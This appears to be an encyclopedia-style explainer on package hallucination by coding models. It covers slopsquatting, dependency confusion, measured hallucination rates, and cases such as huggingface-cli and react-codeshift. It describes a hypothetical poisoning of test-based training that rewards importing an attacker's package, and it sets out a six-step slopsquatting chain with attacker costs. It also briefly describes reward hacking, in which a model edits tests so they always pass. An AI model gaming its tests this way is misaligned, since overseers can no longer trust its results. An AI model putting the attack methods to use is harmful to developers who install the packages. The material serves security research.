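# Package hallucination and tests that reward importing attacker-controlled dependencies

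## Packages, registries and training by tests

Package hallucination is an error in which a language model writing code refers to a software package that does not exist. This is a security risk because the missing name is usually unregistered, so anyone can register it and publish malware under it, which others may then install. A related error is the misnamed package, where the name exists but belongs to a different package from the one the task needs.

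AI companies train coding models partly by trial and error on programming tasks, using automatic tests to decide which attempts count as successes. A newer concern is that an attacker could alter those tests to pass only code that imports the attacker's package. Training would then reward the model for importing it.

### Packages and registries

A package is a bundle of reusable code that programmers can install and import into their programs. Most programs use packages written by other people, and these are called the program's dependencies. A program that draws charts, for example, will normally depend on a charting package. Dependencies have dependencies of their own, so a single install can bring in dozens of packages the programmer never named.

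Most packages come from a registry, a public service from which anyone can install them by name. Python's registry is PyPI, the Python Package Index, and JavaScript's is npm, which GitHub runs. PHP, Ruby and Perl have registries too. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) puts the number of actively maintained packages in the millions and yearly download requests in the trillions. By its own count, PyPI alone holds roughly 9.9 million releases, each of which is one version of one package.

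To install a Python package, a programmer types `pip install` followed by the package's name. The standard installer, pip, looks the name up on PyPI, downloads the latest version unless the command specifies another, and then does the same for each dependency. It doesn't check that the package is the one the programmer had in mind. If nobody has registered the name, the install stops with an error. A made-up name is therefore harmless only until someone registers it, because pip will then install the package regardless of who that person is.

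### When a package's code runs

Installing a package can run its author's code before the programmer uses the package. According to pip's *Secure installs*, installation by default "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". Some packages come as wheels, which are ready-built archives, and others as source distributions, which the installer has to build first. According to Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks*, installing a wheel only unpacks its files, while building a source distribution can execute whatever code the author put there. Installing a wheel can still lead to code execution if any of its direct or indirect dependencies exists only as a source distribution.

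npm long had an equivalent in install scripts, commands that a package could have npm run during installation. Version 12 of the npm installer changed the default in July 2026. Dependencies' scripts now run only if the user has allowed them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). That closes the earliest opening for people who have upgraded, but importing the package remains a way in. An import statement loads the package's code and executes it, normally with the same access to files, passwords and the network as the program that imports it. No default setting can remove this, since running the code is the whole purpose of installing the package.

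In 2026 attackers got malware into version 1.82.8 of litellm, a widely used Python package. The release contained a file that Python runs every time it starts, even if no program imports litellm, according to the notice in Schneier on Security's *Python Supply-Chain Compromise* (2026).

In an undated survey by the pip project, 134 of 164 participants said they rarely or never audited a package's code before installing it. They lacked the time or expertise, or trusted the wider community to notice problems; one assumed that anything on PyPI "must be alright".

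### What the registries check

Nobody at PyPI has to approve a new package before it goes live. When Mohta asked on a Python mailing list in the 2010s how to control malicious uploads, the reply was that anyone could upload code and that the registry would remove malicious packages once they were reported. The registry still relies heavily on reports. People create about 700 to 800 new projects there every day, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), and outside security researchers regularly scan for malware and report what they find. PyPI then quarantines the package, sometimes automatically if the reporters have a good record. The upload checks PyPI announced more recently address other problems, such as malformed archives and version numbers longer than 128 characters.

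The first report of the malicious litellm versions arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and the quarantine came at 2 hours and 32 minutes. By then the versions had more than 119,000 downloads. litellm has many users who can raise the alarm. A new malicious package with an obscure name could presumably go unnoticed for much longer, though it would also have far fewer victims.

npm has moved further towards checking first. In July 2026 it announced an automatic scan of every newly published package before anyone can install it. The scan typically takes about five minutes, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). Depending on the result, npm publishes the package, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. So a human being looks at some first uploads to npm, but not at most of them.

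It is hard to judge how much malware the scan catches, because GitHub gave no detection rate. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomed the change but noted that by April 2026 GitHub was already scanning every npm package version after publication, and plenty of malware had stayed up anyway. The article's author expected the new scan to stop crude malware and lazy imitations of popular names. It would probably miss a package whose first version is clean and whose payload arrives in an update three weeks later. It would also miss packages whose harm lies in the name, because the code doesn't reveal it. Both gaps matter for hallucinated names, since someone who registers one can publish harmless code under it, pass the scan and decide later whether to attack its users.

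### Install names and import names

A Python package's install name is its name on the registry, which programmers use with `pip install`. Its import name is the one that code uses to load it. The two usually match by convention, but PyPI does not enforce any relationship between them, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package*. For example, a programmer installs the image-processing library `Pillow` but writes `import PIL` to use it. Pillow began as a spin-off of an older library called PIL, and its developers kept the import name so that existing programs would still work. One package can also supply several import names, as `attrs` does with `attrs` and the older `attr`.

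Capitalization also mostly doesn't matter in install names, and hyphens and underscores are interchangeable, whereas import names are case-sensitive and cannot contain hyphens.

It is therefore unsafe to infer an install command from an import line. Someone who sees `import NAME` and installs the registry package called `NAME` may get an unrelated package, possibly a malicious one. A language model can make the same mistake, getting the import right and the install command wrong, because source code is full of import lines while the matching install names are often in a separate file or missing.

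Each package on a registry has a unique install name, but several packages can provide the same import name. A working import line therefore shows that some installed package supplies a module of that name, but not whose package it is. This ambiguity is less common in JavaScript, because the name in npm's install command is normally also the name in the code.

### Attacks that exploit names

Typosquatting means registering a name close to that of a real package, such as a popular name with one letter missing, to catch people who mistype it. It is common in registry malware. PyPI reported that most malicious uploads to its registry arrive as new packages, and typosquats are one of the usual forms.

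In a dependency confusion attack, an attacker who learns the name of a company's private package publishes a public package under the same name with a higher version number. Many companies keep internal code on their own registry and set their installers to check both it and the public registry, so the installer may install the attacker's package instead. Gebauer (2017) described the problem in *The sad and insecure state of commercial private package indexes* after finding that two commercial services recommended such a setup, which let an attacker run code on a customer's machine just by guessing a private package's name. The attack became widely known in February 2021, when the security researcher Alex Birsan published an account of using it against more than 35 large companies.

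Slopsquatting is registering a name that language models are known or expected to hallucinate. The word combines "slop", slang for low-grade AI output, with "typosquatting". Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, coined it in April 2025 in a conversation with the software developer Andrew Nesbitt, who then posted it on Mastodon. They had been discussing registries' logs of failed lookups, which list the missing packages that people have tried to install and so would show a squatter which names are most worth registering. Security researchers had described the risk by 2023.

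Slopsquatting requires little of the attacker. In Li and Gao's scenario, the attacker is an ordinary user of the same model as the victim, with no access to its training data or inner workings. The attacker asks the model programming questions, notes which packages it recommends, checks which of them are missing from the registry and publishes packages under those names. The victim is harmed by copying the model's answer exactly, without any typing mistake. The answer tends to look convincing because a model that invents a package often supplies detailed examples of how to call its functions.

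### Training by tests

Reinforcement learning trains a system through the consequences of its actions. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats it as a framework for making sequences of decisions under uncertainty, where the consequences may be delayed. In its simplest form, the system acts, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

People can score a language model's answers by comparing them, but that is slow and expensive. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judge with a program. Coding suits this method well because programmers already write automatic tests for their software. A test runs code on some input and compares the result with the correct one, and a collection of tests is called a test suite.

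In a coding task, a model might have to repair a function that crashes whenever its input file is empty. The training environment consists of a copy of the project's files, a set of installed packages and a test suite. The model works in a sandbox, an isolated system that keeps its mistakes from affecting other machines. It can read and edit files, run commands and, in some environments, install more packages. When it finishes, a verifier, usually the test suite and the code that runs it, determines the reward. A common rule gives full reward if every test passes and none otherwise.

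The model attempts the same task several times, and the attempts differ because its output is partly random. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to make whatever it did in the passing attempts more likely and whatever it did in the failing ones less likely. This process repeats over many tasks.

In this basic form, the reward applies to the whole attempt. A pass reinforces the repair that fixed the crash, but also everything else the model wrote, including the packages it imported. Over time, most of these incidental choices get little net reinforcement, because they appear in failing attempts about as often as in passing ones. A choice that the tests require continues to be reinforced because it appears in every pass.

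Passing a test is also only a proxy for what the developers want. A test can confirm that a list is in the right order without checking which package sorted it or what else that package did.

### Poisoning and reward hacking

Data poisoning is tampering with a model's training material to change how the trained model behaves. When a model learns by predicting text, that material is text, but in RLVR it also includes the tasks, the files and installed packages in each environment, and the tests. An attacker who writes or alters a test so that it rewards the behavior they want is therefore poisoning the data, even if all the task text the model reads is harmless.

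In reward hacking, by contrast, the model gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw that the developers left by accident, and no outsider chooses what it learns from that flaw. Instead of repairing a function, it might edit the test file so that the tests always pass, or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

The training algorithm treats reward hacking and poisoning alike because it receives only the reward. Evidence of reward hacking is therefore relevant to poisoning: it shows whether a model can learn the behavior a faulty test rewards, though not whether an attacker could get such a test into a company's training set or keep it there. Developers looking for reward hacking search for attempts that passed without doing the task. This search can miss a tampered test, because the model may do the task correctly while also importing an unnecessary package.

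Suppose an attacker controls a registry package called `PACKAGE-X` and gets a tampered test into a training environment where that package is available. The task is to read dates from a text file, which Python can do with its standard library. The test fails any solution that doesn't import `PACKAGE-X`, even a correct one, so only the occasional attempt that imports it earns the full reward. With enough repetition, the model might begin to recommend `PACKAGE-X` to its users, whose machines would then run the attacker's code. This is an inference from how the parts work. No published experiment appears to have carried out the whole sequence.

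## How often models name the wrong package, and why the same names recur

Researchers measure package hallucination by giving a model a large set of coding prompts, collecting the package names in its answers and looking each name up in the registry. Published rates run from under 1% to over 90%. The studies use different prompts, methods for extracting names and units of counting, as well as different models.

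*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models. About two years later, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) used the same prompts to test five newer models.

### From prompts to a percentage

Half of the shared prompts are questions on 240 topics from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For the other half, Spracklen and colleagues had a language model turn the descriptions of the most downloaded packages into coding tasks. That gave them about 19,200 prompts for Python and as many for JavaScript.

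*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) used a much smaller set of prompts, with 13 tasks each asked in seven ways and repeated five times, for 455 answers per language from each model. Some of the tasks are odd, such as drawing a schematic on a Tektronix 4051, a computer from the 1970s. Hallucination rates from such prompts don't transfer easily to everyday programming.

The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. When Li and Gao put ordinary programming questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, 8.36% of the Python packages in its answers did not exist. When they asked the same questions and also requested a package, the rate was 37.09%. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) put made-up package names in prompts for small models, and hallucination rates rose by up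 to 45 percentage points. For Ruby, the rates reached 80.9% to 95.2%.

A package's import name can differ from its install name, so Spracklen and colleagues ignored import lines when extracting package names. They collected any install commands that the models wrote unprompted, then asked each model which packages its code needed and which packages would help with the original task. Most of the names came from these two questions. For GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the study, install commands supplied 1,381 of 76,313 Python names. Churilov asked no extra questions and took the names from the install commands and import lines in each answer.

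This difference could make the comparison between the two studies unreliable, because GPT-4o-mini did very badly when Li and Gao asked it for packages. In the 2024 data, though, GPT-4 Turbo invented 3.77% of the names in its Python install commands and 3.59% of its Python names overall, so the source of the names made little difference for that model.

Spracklen and colleagues then checked whether each name existed by comparing it with lists of every package on PyPI and npm as of 10 January 2024. Churilov queried the live registries in November 2026, using two methods per registry in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as absent only if all the checks agreed.

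Researchers also have to decide what to count. Suppose a model gives ten answers. Nine name two real packages each, and the tenth names 12 packages, six of them invented. The rate of invention is 20% if researchers count package mentions (six of 30), 10% if they count answers with at least one invented package (one of ten), and 5% if they average the share of invented packages in each answer.

Spracklen and colleagues counted mentions, Krishna and colleagues counted answers, and Churilov reported both. The share of answers is probably closer to a user's risk, because one bad install command can cause harm. The share of mentions is better for judging how reliable a model's names are, because a model can't improve it simply by refusing to answer.

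### Errors in the count

A name that is missing from a list of packages isn't always invented. The most common reason in Churilov's data was a correct import line for a package with a different install name, as with `import PIL` and Pillow. The correction for these cases used a table of about 1,157 pairs of import and install names. It applied only to names that never appeared in an install command, since using the import name with `pip install` is a mistake when the install name is different.

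An earlier count had found 1,394 apparent hallucinations by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, but only 1,098 remained after 296 were excluded. The excluded names comprised 189 import names of real packages, 51 packages that existed when the model named them but were missing from the older lists, 44 strings that no registry would accept as a name, and 12 uncertain cases or spelling variants. The other four models' rates also fell by about a fifth.

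Checking too late causes the opposite error. By November, other people had registered 25 of the names that did not exist when the models wrote them in April, so a lookup in November would have counted them as real. Churilov compared each package's creation date with the time of the answer and still counted these names as hallucinations. Krishna and colleagues went further and counted any package first registered after the model's training data ended as a hallucination, reasoning that the model could not have learned of it.

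Python's standard library modules, such as `os` and `json`, need no separate package and don't appear in any registry. Djire and colleagues found that counting them as hallucinations had raised the measured rates for Python by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov checked for this error and found no such names among the candidates. The error's effect on the 2024 figures for open models is unclear.

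If an attacker registered an invented name before the researchers made their list, the name counts as real, and no lookup can correct that error. Spracklen and colleagues called their rates a lower bound for this reason, though some of the other errors push the rates up.

### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues tested three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 13 open models, which anyone can download and run. Fourteen models wrote both Python and JavaScript, and two wrote only Python. Together they produced 576,000 code samples. The hallucination rate averaged 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. In Python, the rates ranged from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo to 26.12% for CodeLlama 7B, a small open model from Meta. Every model that wrote both languages had a higher rate in JavaScript.

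People usually quote this study's overall rate of 19.7%, which comes from 440,445 invented names among the 2.23 million package names the models produced. That rate pools 16 models that nobody uses together, and open models dominate the pool. The three OpenAI models supplied about 17% of the names but less than 5% of the invented ones. Even in 2024, 19.7% was nearly four times the rate for the commercial models.

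The 19.7% figure also looks more recent than it is, because the paper appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) noted in *Package Hallucinations*, a shorter account of the work, that the project had begun in February 2024 and that its models were already dated. Djire and colleagues still cited the figure in 2026.

### The 2026 replication

Churilov tested two models from Anthropic, one each from OpenAI and Google, and an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each model answered each prompt once in late April 2026, giving 199,840 answers. The rates below come from the paper's fourth version, which replaced all earlier figures in November 2026.

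| Model | Share of mentions | Share of answers | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% |

Counted by mentions, these models invent package names about as often as OpenAI's 2024 models did. That is surprisingly little progress, considering how much better models became at programming in the same two years. The open model did improve on its predecessors, the three DeepSeek models in the 2024 study, which invented between 14% and 17% of their Python package names. But we can't conclude from one open model that open models in general have caught up.

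Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per package mention but the lowest per answer. It refused or returned no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts, and an answer without code can't contain an invented package. Among its remaining answers, about 3.1% contained one, which ranks it third.

Every model now hallucinates packages more often in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of 2024. Churilov suggests that models have learned npm's naming conventions more thoroughly than Python's, which are less regular. The change of method may also have contributed, because the 2026 study reads import lines and corrects for only the more common Python packages whose import and install names differ. Valid imports of the rest still count as hallucinations, a problem JavaScript mostly avoids.

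The results have other limits too:

- The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates too low. There was no fresh set of prompts to check this.
- The study left out smaller models, including the compressed versions that people run on their own computers. Their rates may still resemble those of 2024.
- GPT-5.4-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, and DeepSeek may have changed the model behind its service during or shortly after the test.
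- None of the models worked as an agent that could search the web or run its own commands.

The omission of agents may matter most, because so much programming is now done with them. An agent that tries to install a package that doesn't exist gets an error and can look for the right name, unless an attacker has already registered the wrong one. The only figure for agents in these sources comes from *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026), which found 34 different package names in a month of coding-agent logs from one computer. Only one was missing from the registries, and that was Schipper's own unpublished package.

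### Model size and Rust

Krishna and colleagues tested 11 models on Python, JavaScript and Rust. Every model invented packages, but larger models generally did so less often. Hallucination rate and the logarithm of model size had a correlation of −0.59. The reported p-value of 0.00028 is consistent with a calculation that used 33 data points, one for each model in each language. The three results from each model are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than this suggests.

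Smaller models sometimes hallucinate packages less often than larger ones. Llama 3.1 8B had a lower average rate than the 70B version, 15.24% against 22.78%. In the 2026 data, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger Sonnet.

Three of the 11 models are versions of Llama 3.1 70B that differ in their later training. Their average rates were 1.76%, 12.75% and 22.78%. The three are the same size, so later training seems the most likely cause of the differences. Part of the gap could also come from how many packages each version names, since a version that names fewer per answer has fewer chances to get one wrong.

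Rust had the highest average rate, 24.74%, compared with 23.14% for Python and 14.73% for JavaScript. The average gap between Rust and Python is small, but it was larger for GPT-4o, the strongest model in the test on standard coding benchmarks, which invented packages in 10.99% of its Rust answers and 3.52% of its Python answers. One likely reason for Rust's higher rate is that models are trained on less Rust code. Another is that Rust's registry, crates.io, had about 170,000 packages, while JavaScript's npm had 3.4 million. A made-up name is more likely to match an existing npm package by accident, and the lookup then counts it as correct.

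The Python figure in this comparison may include correct imports that were counted as inventions, because Krishna and colleagues compared names from import lines with the names on PyPI. Spracklen and colleagues had rejected that method.

### Misnamed packages

These rates leave out wrong names that belong to existing packages, because a lookup accepts any name that exists. Suppose someone asks for Python code that extracts tables from PDF files. The right package is `tabula-py`, but a model may write `pip install tabula`. When Schipper checked PyPI in September 2026, `tabula` was an unrelated author's tool for formatting plain-text tables, last updated in November 2012. The install would succeed, but the PDF code would fail. A malicious owner of such a name could do worse harm.

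Similarly, when a model names the package `haystack`, its code usually needs the framework for building applications on language models, which has the install name `haystack-ai`. The name `haystack` installs a different package, which searches a computer's memory for data structures.

It is hard to say how often models name the wrong package. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave 300 prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, then gave a larger model the prompts it failed. About a third of the prompts were meant to provoke invented package names. Their detector flagged 179 package mentions as hallucinations, and 90 of those names were already on PyPI. They concluded that about half of the hallucinated recommendations were existing squats or low-quality lookalikes.

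That conclusion is doubtful. The name `pil` accounts for 36 of the 90 flags, and the detector collects names from import lines as well as install commands. `import PIL` is correct code for anyone who has installed Pillow, just as `import tabula` is correct for users of `tabula-py`. The detector corrected import names only when the lookup found nothing, and PyPI has an old project called `pil`, so the correction didn't run for that name. A classifier then made the decision, mainly from how many maintainers the package listed and whether it linked to GitHub. Neither shows whether the package suits the task. Some of the 90 flags are probably real misnamings, but the count doesn't separate them from correct imports.

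Li and Gao searched by hand for one kind of misnaming, packages with very generic names, and found between 5 and 22 per model. One model recommended `package-name`, a leftover placeholder that is also the name of a real npm package from an unrelated project.

Djire and colleagues tried to measure relevance automatically. They wrote each prompt from the description of a real package, then checked whether the model recommended that package or ones with similar descriptions. Under this measure, `tabula` should get no credit for a PDF task, but a useful general-purpose package would also score lower if its description used different words. The measure gives a rough idea of whether recommendations are useful, but not a rate of misnaming.

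### Names that come back

An attacker benefits from registering an invented package name only if the model also gives that name to other people. To measure how often names recur, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had already produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, between one and nine times in 18%, and never in 39%.

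The repetition test covered four of the 16 models, and its settings may have favoured repetition. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. In the main experiment, the researchers asked for package lists at a temperature of 0.01, at which the same question will nearly always get the same answer. If the repetition test also used that temperature, the setting accounts for some of the 43%.

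A newer paper, *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026), suggests that models do tend to repeat invented names, though it studied skills, which are add-ons for AI agents, rather than packages. For each prompt, it took the invented skill name that a model gave most often and counted how many of ten runs included it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average was 7.8, and in 53% of cases the name appeared in all ten runs. Because the paper chose the most frequent name after the runs, these figures are somewhat higher than if it had taken a name from one earlier answer and counted how often it recurred.

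Different models mostly invent different names. In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct invented names came from only one model. Li and Gao found an average overlap of 0.62% across their four models, although it was higher within OpenAI's GPT family (6.02%) and Meta's Llama family (11.13%). An attacker would therefore probably need to study each model separately.

By contrast, all five models in Churilov's data invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but they account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. This may explain much of the apparent conflict with the earlier studies, because a count of distinct names gives a name that appeared once the same weight as one that appeared a hundred times. Most invented names can be unique to one model even while a small shared group accounts for a large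 share of the mentions.

Attackers can't publish packages under four of the 104 names, because those names belong to an npm scope, a prefix such as `@ember/` under which only its owner can publish. The four, which include `@ember/service`, are also correct imports in programs written with the Ember web framework. A model that imports one in such a program makes a mistake only if it also tells the user to install it.

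### Why models invent packages

An invented package name is often the model's most likely answer, so random sampling explains only part of the problem. Spracklen and colleagues found that OpenAI's models invented only slightly more packages as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, the range in which people normally use them. Restricting the models to their more probable words didn't help.

One proposed cause is shared training text. AI companies collect much of the same public material, and if tutorials call a package by an informal name, several models may learn it. This fits the 104 shared names and the higher overlap within model families. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini invented 344 of the same names, about a third of their combined total. Churilov thought this overlap could come from shared data or similar naming habits. Nobody outside the companies can tell which without access to the training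 data.

Outdated training text seems to explain few of the invented names. Spracklen and colleagues found that only 0.17% of the invented Python names belonged to packages that had since disappeared from PyPI. Confusion between languages was more common, since 8.7% of the names matched real JavaScript packages. Some of those matches must be accidental, because npm had about five million packages at the time.

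Confusion between import names and install names is a better-supported cause, because it predicts specific errors. A model that has learned `import tabula` may write `pip install tabula`, and many models would make the same mistake because they learn from similar code. The result is a package hallucination if the import name is unregistered, or a misnamed package if someone else owns it.

Models also apply naming patterns where they don't hold. In one of Churilov's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 imported the nonexistent `@opentelemetry/auto` alongside the real `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`. PHP package names have two parts, the publisher's name and the package's, but Li and Gao found that models often gave only one. This was the main reason for PHP's very high hallucination rates, which reached 74.4% for Llama 3.1 8B.

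The rest of a name can come from the wording of the prompt. In slightly more than half of the cases Li and Gao analysed, the invented name was close in meaning to a single word in the prompt. In 5% to 11% of cases, it was apparently just that word.

Simple misspelling explained few of the invented names in 2024. Of the invented Python names, 13.4% were within two characters of a real package, and almost half were at least six characters away. However, of the 104 names that all five newer models invented, 54 are one character away from a registered package. This may be partly because the registries have grown, which makes near matches more likely by chance, but the most widely shared errors may also be the closest to real names.

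These causes explain which wrong name a model produces, but not why it names a package at all when it could leave it out or say it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models hallucinate partly because training and testing reward lucky guesses but not admitting ignorance. The jump Li and Gao saw when they asked for a package fits this argument, since the request makes it harder to answer without naming one.

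Spracklen and colleagues also showed four models a mixture of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the models identified their own inventions with more than 75% accuracy. A model that had learned a false name as fact would presumably have classified it as valid, so these models often seem to have had the information to reject a name they still used when writing code.

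Willingness to refuse doesn't solve the problem by itself. GPT-5.4-mini gave no usable code for almost a third of its prompts and still had the highest share of invented mentions. More importantly, none of these studies trained the same model with different rewards and then counted the packages it invented. It is plausible that models invent packages because training rewards guessing, but the evidence is indirect. It is weaker than the evidence that models confuse names, because that confusion is visible in the errors themselves.

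Training by tests should discourage some of this guessing, because a program that imports a missing package crashes and fails its test. It would do less to prevent wrong install commands, because a test that runs only the code can pass with packages already in the training environment, even if the model tells the user to install the wrong one.

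## How attackers use wrong package names

In typosquatting, dependency confusion and slopsquatting, an attacker publishes a package and waits for someone to install it. The attacks differ mainly in where the attacker gets the package's name, which affects how much the attacker must know beforehand and how easily a defender can spot the package.

### Three naming attacks compared

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Whose mistake it exploits | What a defender can see |
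|---|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting | The name of a popular package | A person mistypes the name | A new package with a name very close to a popular one |
| Dependency confusion | The names of a company's private packages | Someone set the company's installers to check a public registry as well as the private one | A public package with a private package's name, often with a very high version number |
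| Slopsquatting | Which missing names a model tends to produce | The model gives a wrong name, and a person or agent installs it unchecked | Often just a new package with a plausible name |

Typosquatting takes the least preparation, because anyone can look up which packages are popular, and it can catch many people. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) reports that Tschacher counted 45,334 installations of typosquatted packages in two weeks across Python, JavaScript and Ruby.

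Like models, people also confuse import names with install names. The machine-learning library `scikit-learn` is imported as `sklearn`, but PyPI has a separate package called `sklearn`, deprecated in favor of `scikit-learn`. Bagmar and Saraf note that it still had about 1.77 million downloads in a month in 2026. That package is harmless, but its downloads suggest how much traffic a wrong name can attract. Some of the traffic may now come from code that models wrote.

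Dependency confusion requires an attacker to know the names of a target's internal packages. In one case, an attacker published a public package with the same name as an internal dependency of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework. The malicious package stole login keys and other secrets from people who ran the standard install command. Attackers still use this method. In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported 33 malicious npm packages whose names mirrored those of real companies' internal packages. A company can search the public registries for its own private package names, but an outsider usually doesn't know which names to look for.

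A slopsquatter can find hallucinated package names to register by prompting any publicly available model. Defenders have a harder time because these names don't have to resemble a popular package's name or match a private one. To build a watch list, they have to sample the models themselves or get a registry's logs of failed lookups.

Hallucinated names and typosquats overlap, though. Of the 104 names that all five models in Churilov's study invented, 54 are one character away from the name of a registered package. Those 54 account for 1,571 of the 2,699 mentions. A filter for typosquats could catch many of these names, but it would have to compare each new name with every registered package. PyPI alone has about 857,000, so the filter would also flag many legitimate new packages.

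### From sampling a model to running code

Churilov describes slopsquatting as a chain of six steps:

1. The attacker puts coding questions to one or more models and notes which packages in the answers don't exist.
2. The attacker publishes malicious packages under those names.
3. Later, someone asks the same model, or a related one, for code.
4. The model's answer includes one of the names.
5. The installer fetches the attacker's package from the registry.
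6. The attacker's code runs on the victim's machine.

The attacker carries out only the first two steps and has no control over whether the others happen.

The attacker's first step, collecting invented package names, is cheap. Churilov spent about $1,160 on model access to collect 199,840 answers from five models, which is a reasonable estimate of what the same sweep would cost an attacker. The answers contained 2,282 distinct invented names, at about 51 cents each. An attacker could spend less by querying only DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which together cost about $105 and produced 1,005 distinct invented names. These figures leave out the attacker's own work, such as writing the malware and opening accounts, but publishing a package is free.

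Attackers can register only some of the invented names. In April 2026 Churilov sent PyPI's security team an earlier list of names that all five models had invented, including more than 100 for Python. The team replied that outsiders could register 41 of the names. PyPI's list of prohibited names and its rules on equivalent spellings blocked the others. The security company Socket judged 12 of the 18 npm names on the same list to be available.

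Invented package names are less useful to attackers in some other languages. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado found that models invented many package names for Go and .NET that attackers could not exploit. Go has no central registry, so a package's name points to a web domain or an account on a site such as GitHub, and that domain or account often already belongs to someone. The .NET registry reserves certain name prefixes, including Microsoft's, for their owners.

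A single name also reaches few people. In Churilov's data, the 104 shared names each came up about 26 times on average, or roughly once in 7,700 answers. Invented names overall averaged fewer than three mentions each, or about one in 72,000 answers. These averages cover questions on a very wide range of topics, and someone who asks the question that triggers a name is much more likely to see it. An attacker would therefore want either many names or one that belongs to a very common task.

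### The huggingface-cli test

Bar Lanyado, a researcher at the security company Lasso Security, tested whether anyone would install a package whose name models had made up. Models' answers repeatedly included the command `pip install huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has a tool called `huggingface-cli`, but it comes with the `huggingface_hub` package. Nobody had registered `huggingface-cli` on PyPI.

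Lanyado uploaded an empty package under that name. Security scanners and other automated systems also download new packages, so Lanyado uploaded a dummy package with a nonsense name to see how many downloads came from them. In March 2024 Lanyado reported that the empty package had received "more than 30k authentic downloads" in three months.

That number is uncertain. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower count, more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024, and says their cause is unclear. Lanyado's post doesn't explain how the dummy package's downloads entered the calculation. The dummy would also only help account for automated systems that download everything, not for people who guessed the name themselves, which is easy to do when the tool's command is `huggingface-cli`. A single automated build system can also download the same package hundreds of times.

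Written instructions may have added to the total. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the wrong command appeared in the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, a research project from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone who followed them would have installed the empty package without asking a model anything. Whoever wrote the instructions may have got the command from a model or guessed it independently.

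The test is good evidence that a package name invented by models can attract thousands of installations, but much weaker evidence of how many of those installations a model caused. It is also a single, favourable case, because the name was an obvious guess for a popular tool.

### One invented name in 237 repositories

*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) describes a case in which written instructions played an even larger part. Charlie Eriksen, who writes for the security company Aikido, was searching GitHub for commands that use `npx`, a tool that downloads and runs an npm package in one step. The name `react-codeshift` came up in more than 200 repositories, or shared folders of code, but no such package existed. The name looks like a blend of `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`, two real packages that help programmers update old code.

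On 14 January 2026, Eriksen registered the name with a harmless placeholder. By then, 237 repositories referred to it. All the references came from one upload in October 2025, when someone added 47 AI-written skills to a repository, apparently without human review. Two of the skills told agents to run the missing package. About 100 of the 237 repositories were direct copies that kept the file in its original place. One person had copied the file into more than 30 of their own repositories, and someone had translated it into Japanese.

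A model therefore made the mistake at most a few times, and people spread it to the 237 repositories by copying. This exposes more users to the attack, because an invented name that gets into popular instructions can reach people whose own models would never have produced it.

Few people seem to have run the command, however, and none of the repositories was a major project. The placeholder had about 74 downloads on its first day, which Eriksen attributes to mirrors and scanners, and then only 12 over the next five days, at one to four a day. Placeholders for missing names normally get no downloads after the first day, so Eriksen concluded that agents were following the skills. That is plausible, but a person running the same command would add to the download count in the same way.

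### The npm campaign of August 2026

In August 2026 several security companies reported hundreds of malicious packages on npm. Counts varied with the date and method: 788 from OpenSourceMalware, 789 from Socket's *Flooding Dropper* (2026) and 846 from Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* (2026). CloudSEK (2026) found 993 after searching its own archive of npm packages. Most of the packages ran their code when imported, so blocking install scripts gave little protection. The code then downloaded more malware for Windows, macOS or Linux.

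If the names had come from models, this would be by far the largest known case of slopsquatting. Some coverage presented it as slopsquatting, including Loupia (2026), whose headline, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, translates as "Nearly 800 malicious npm packages exploit AI hallucinations".

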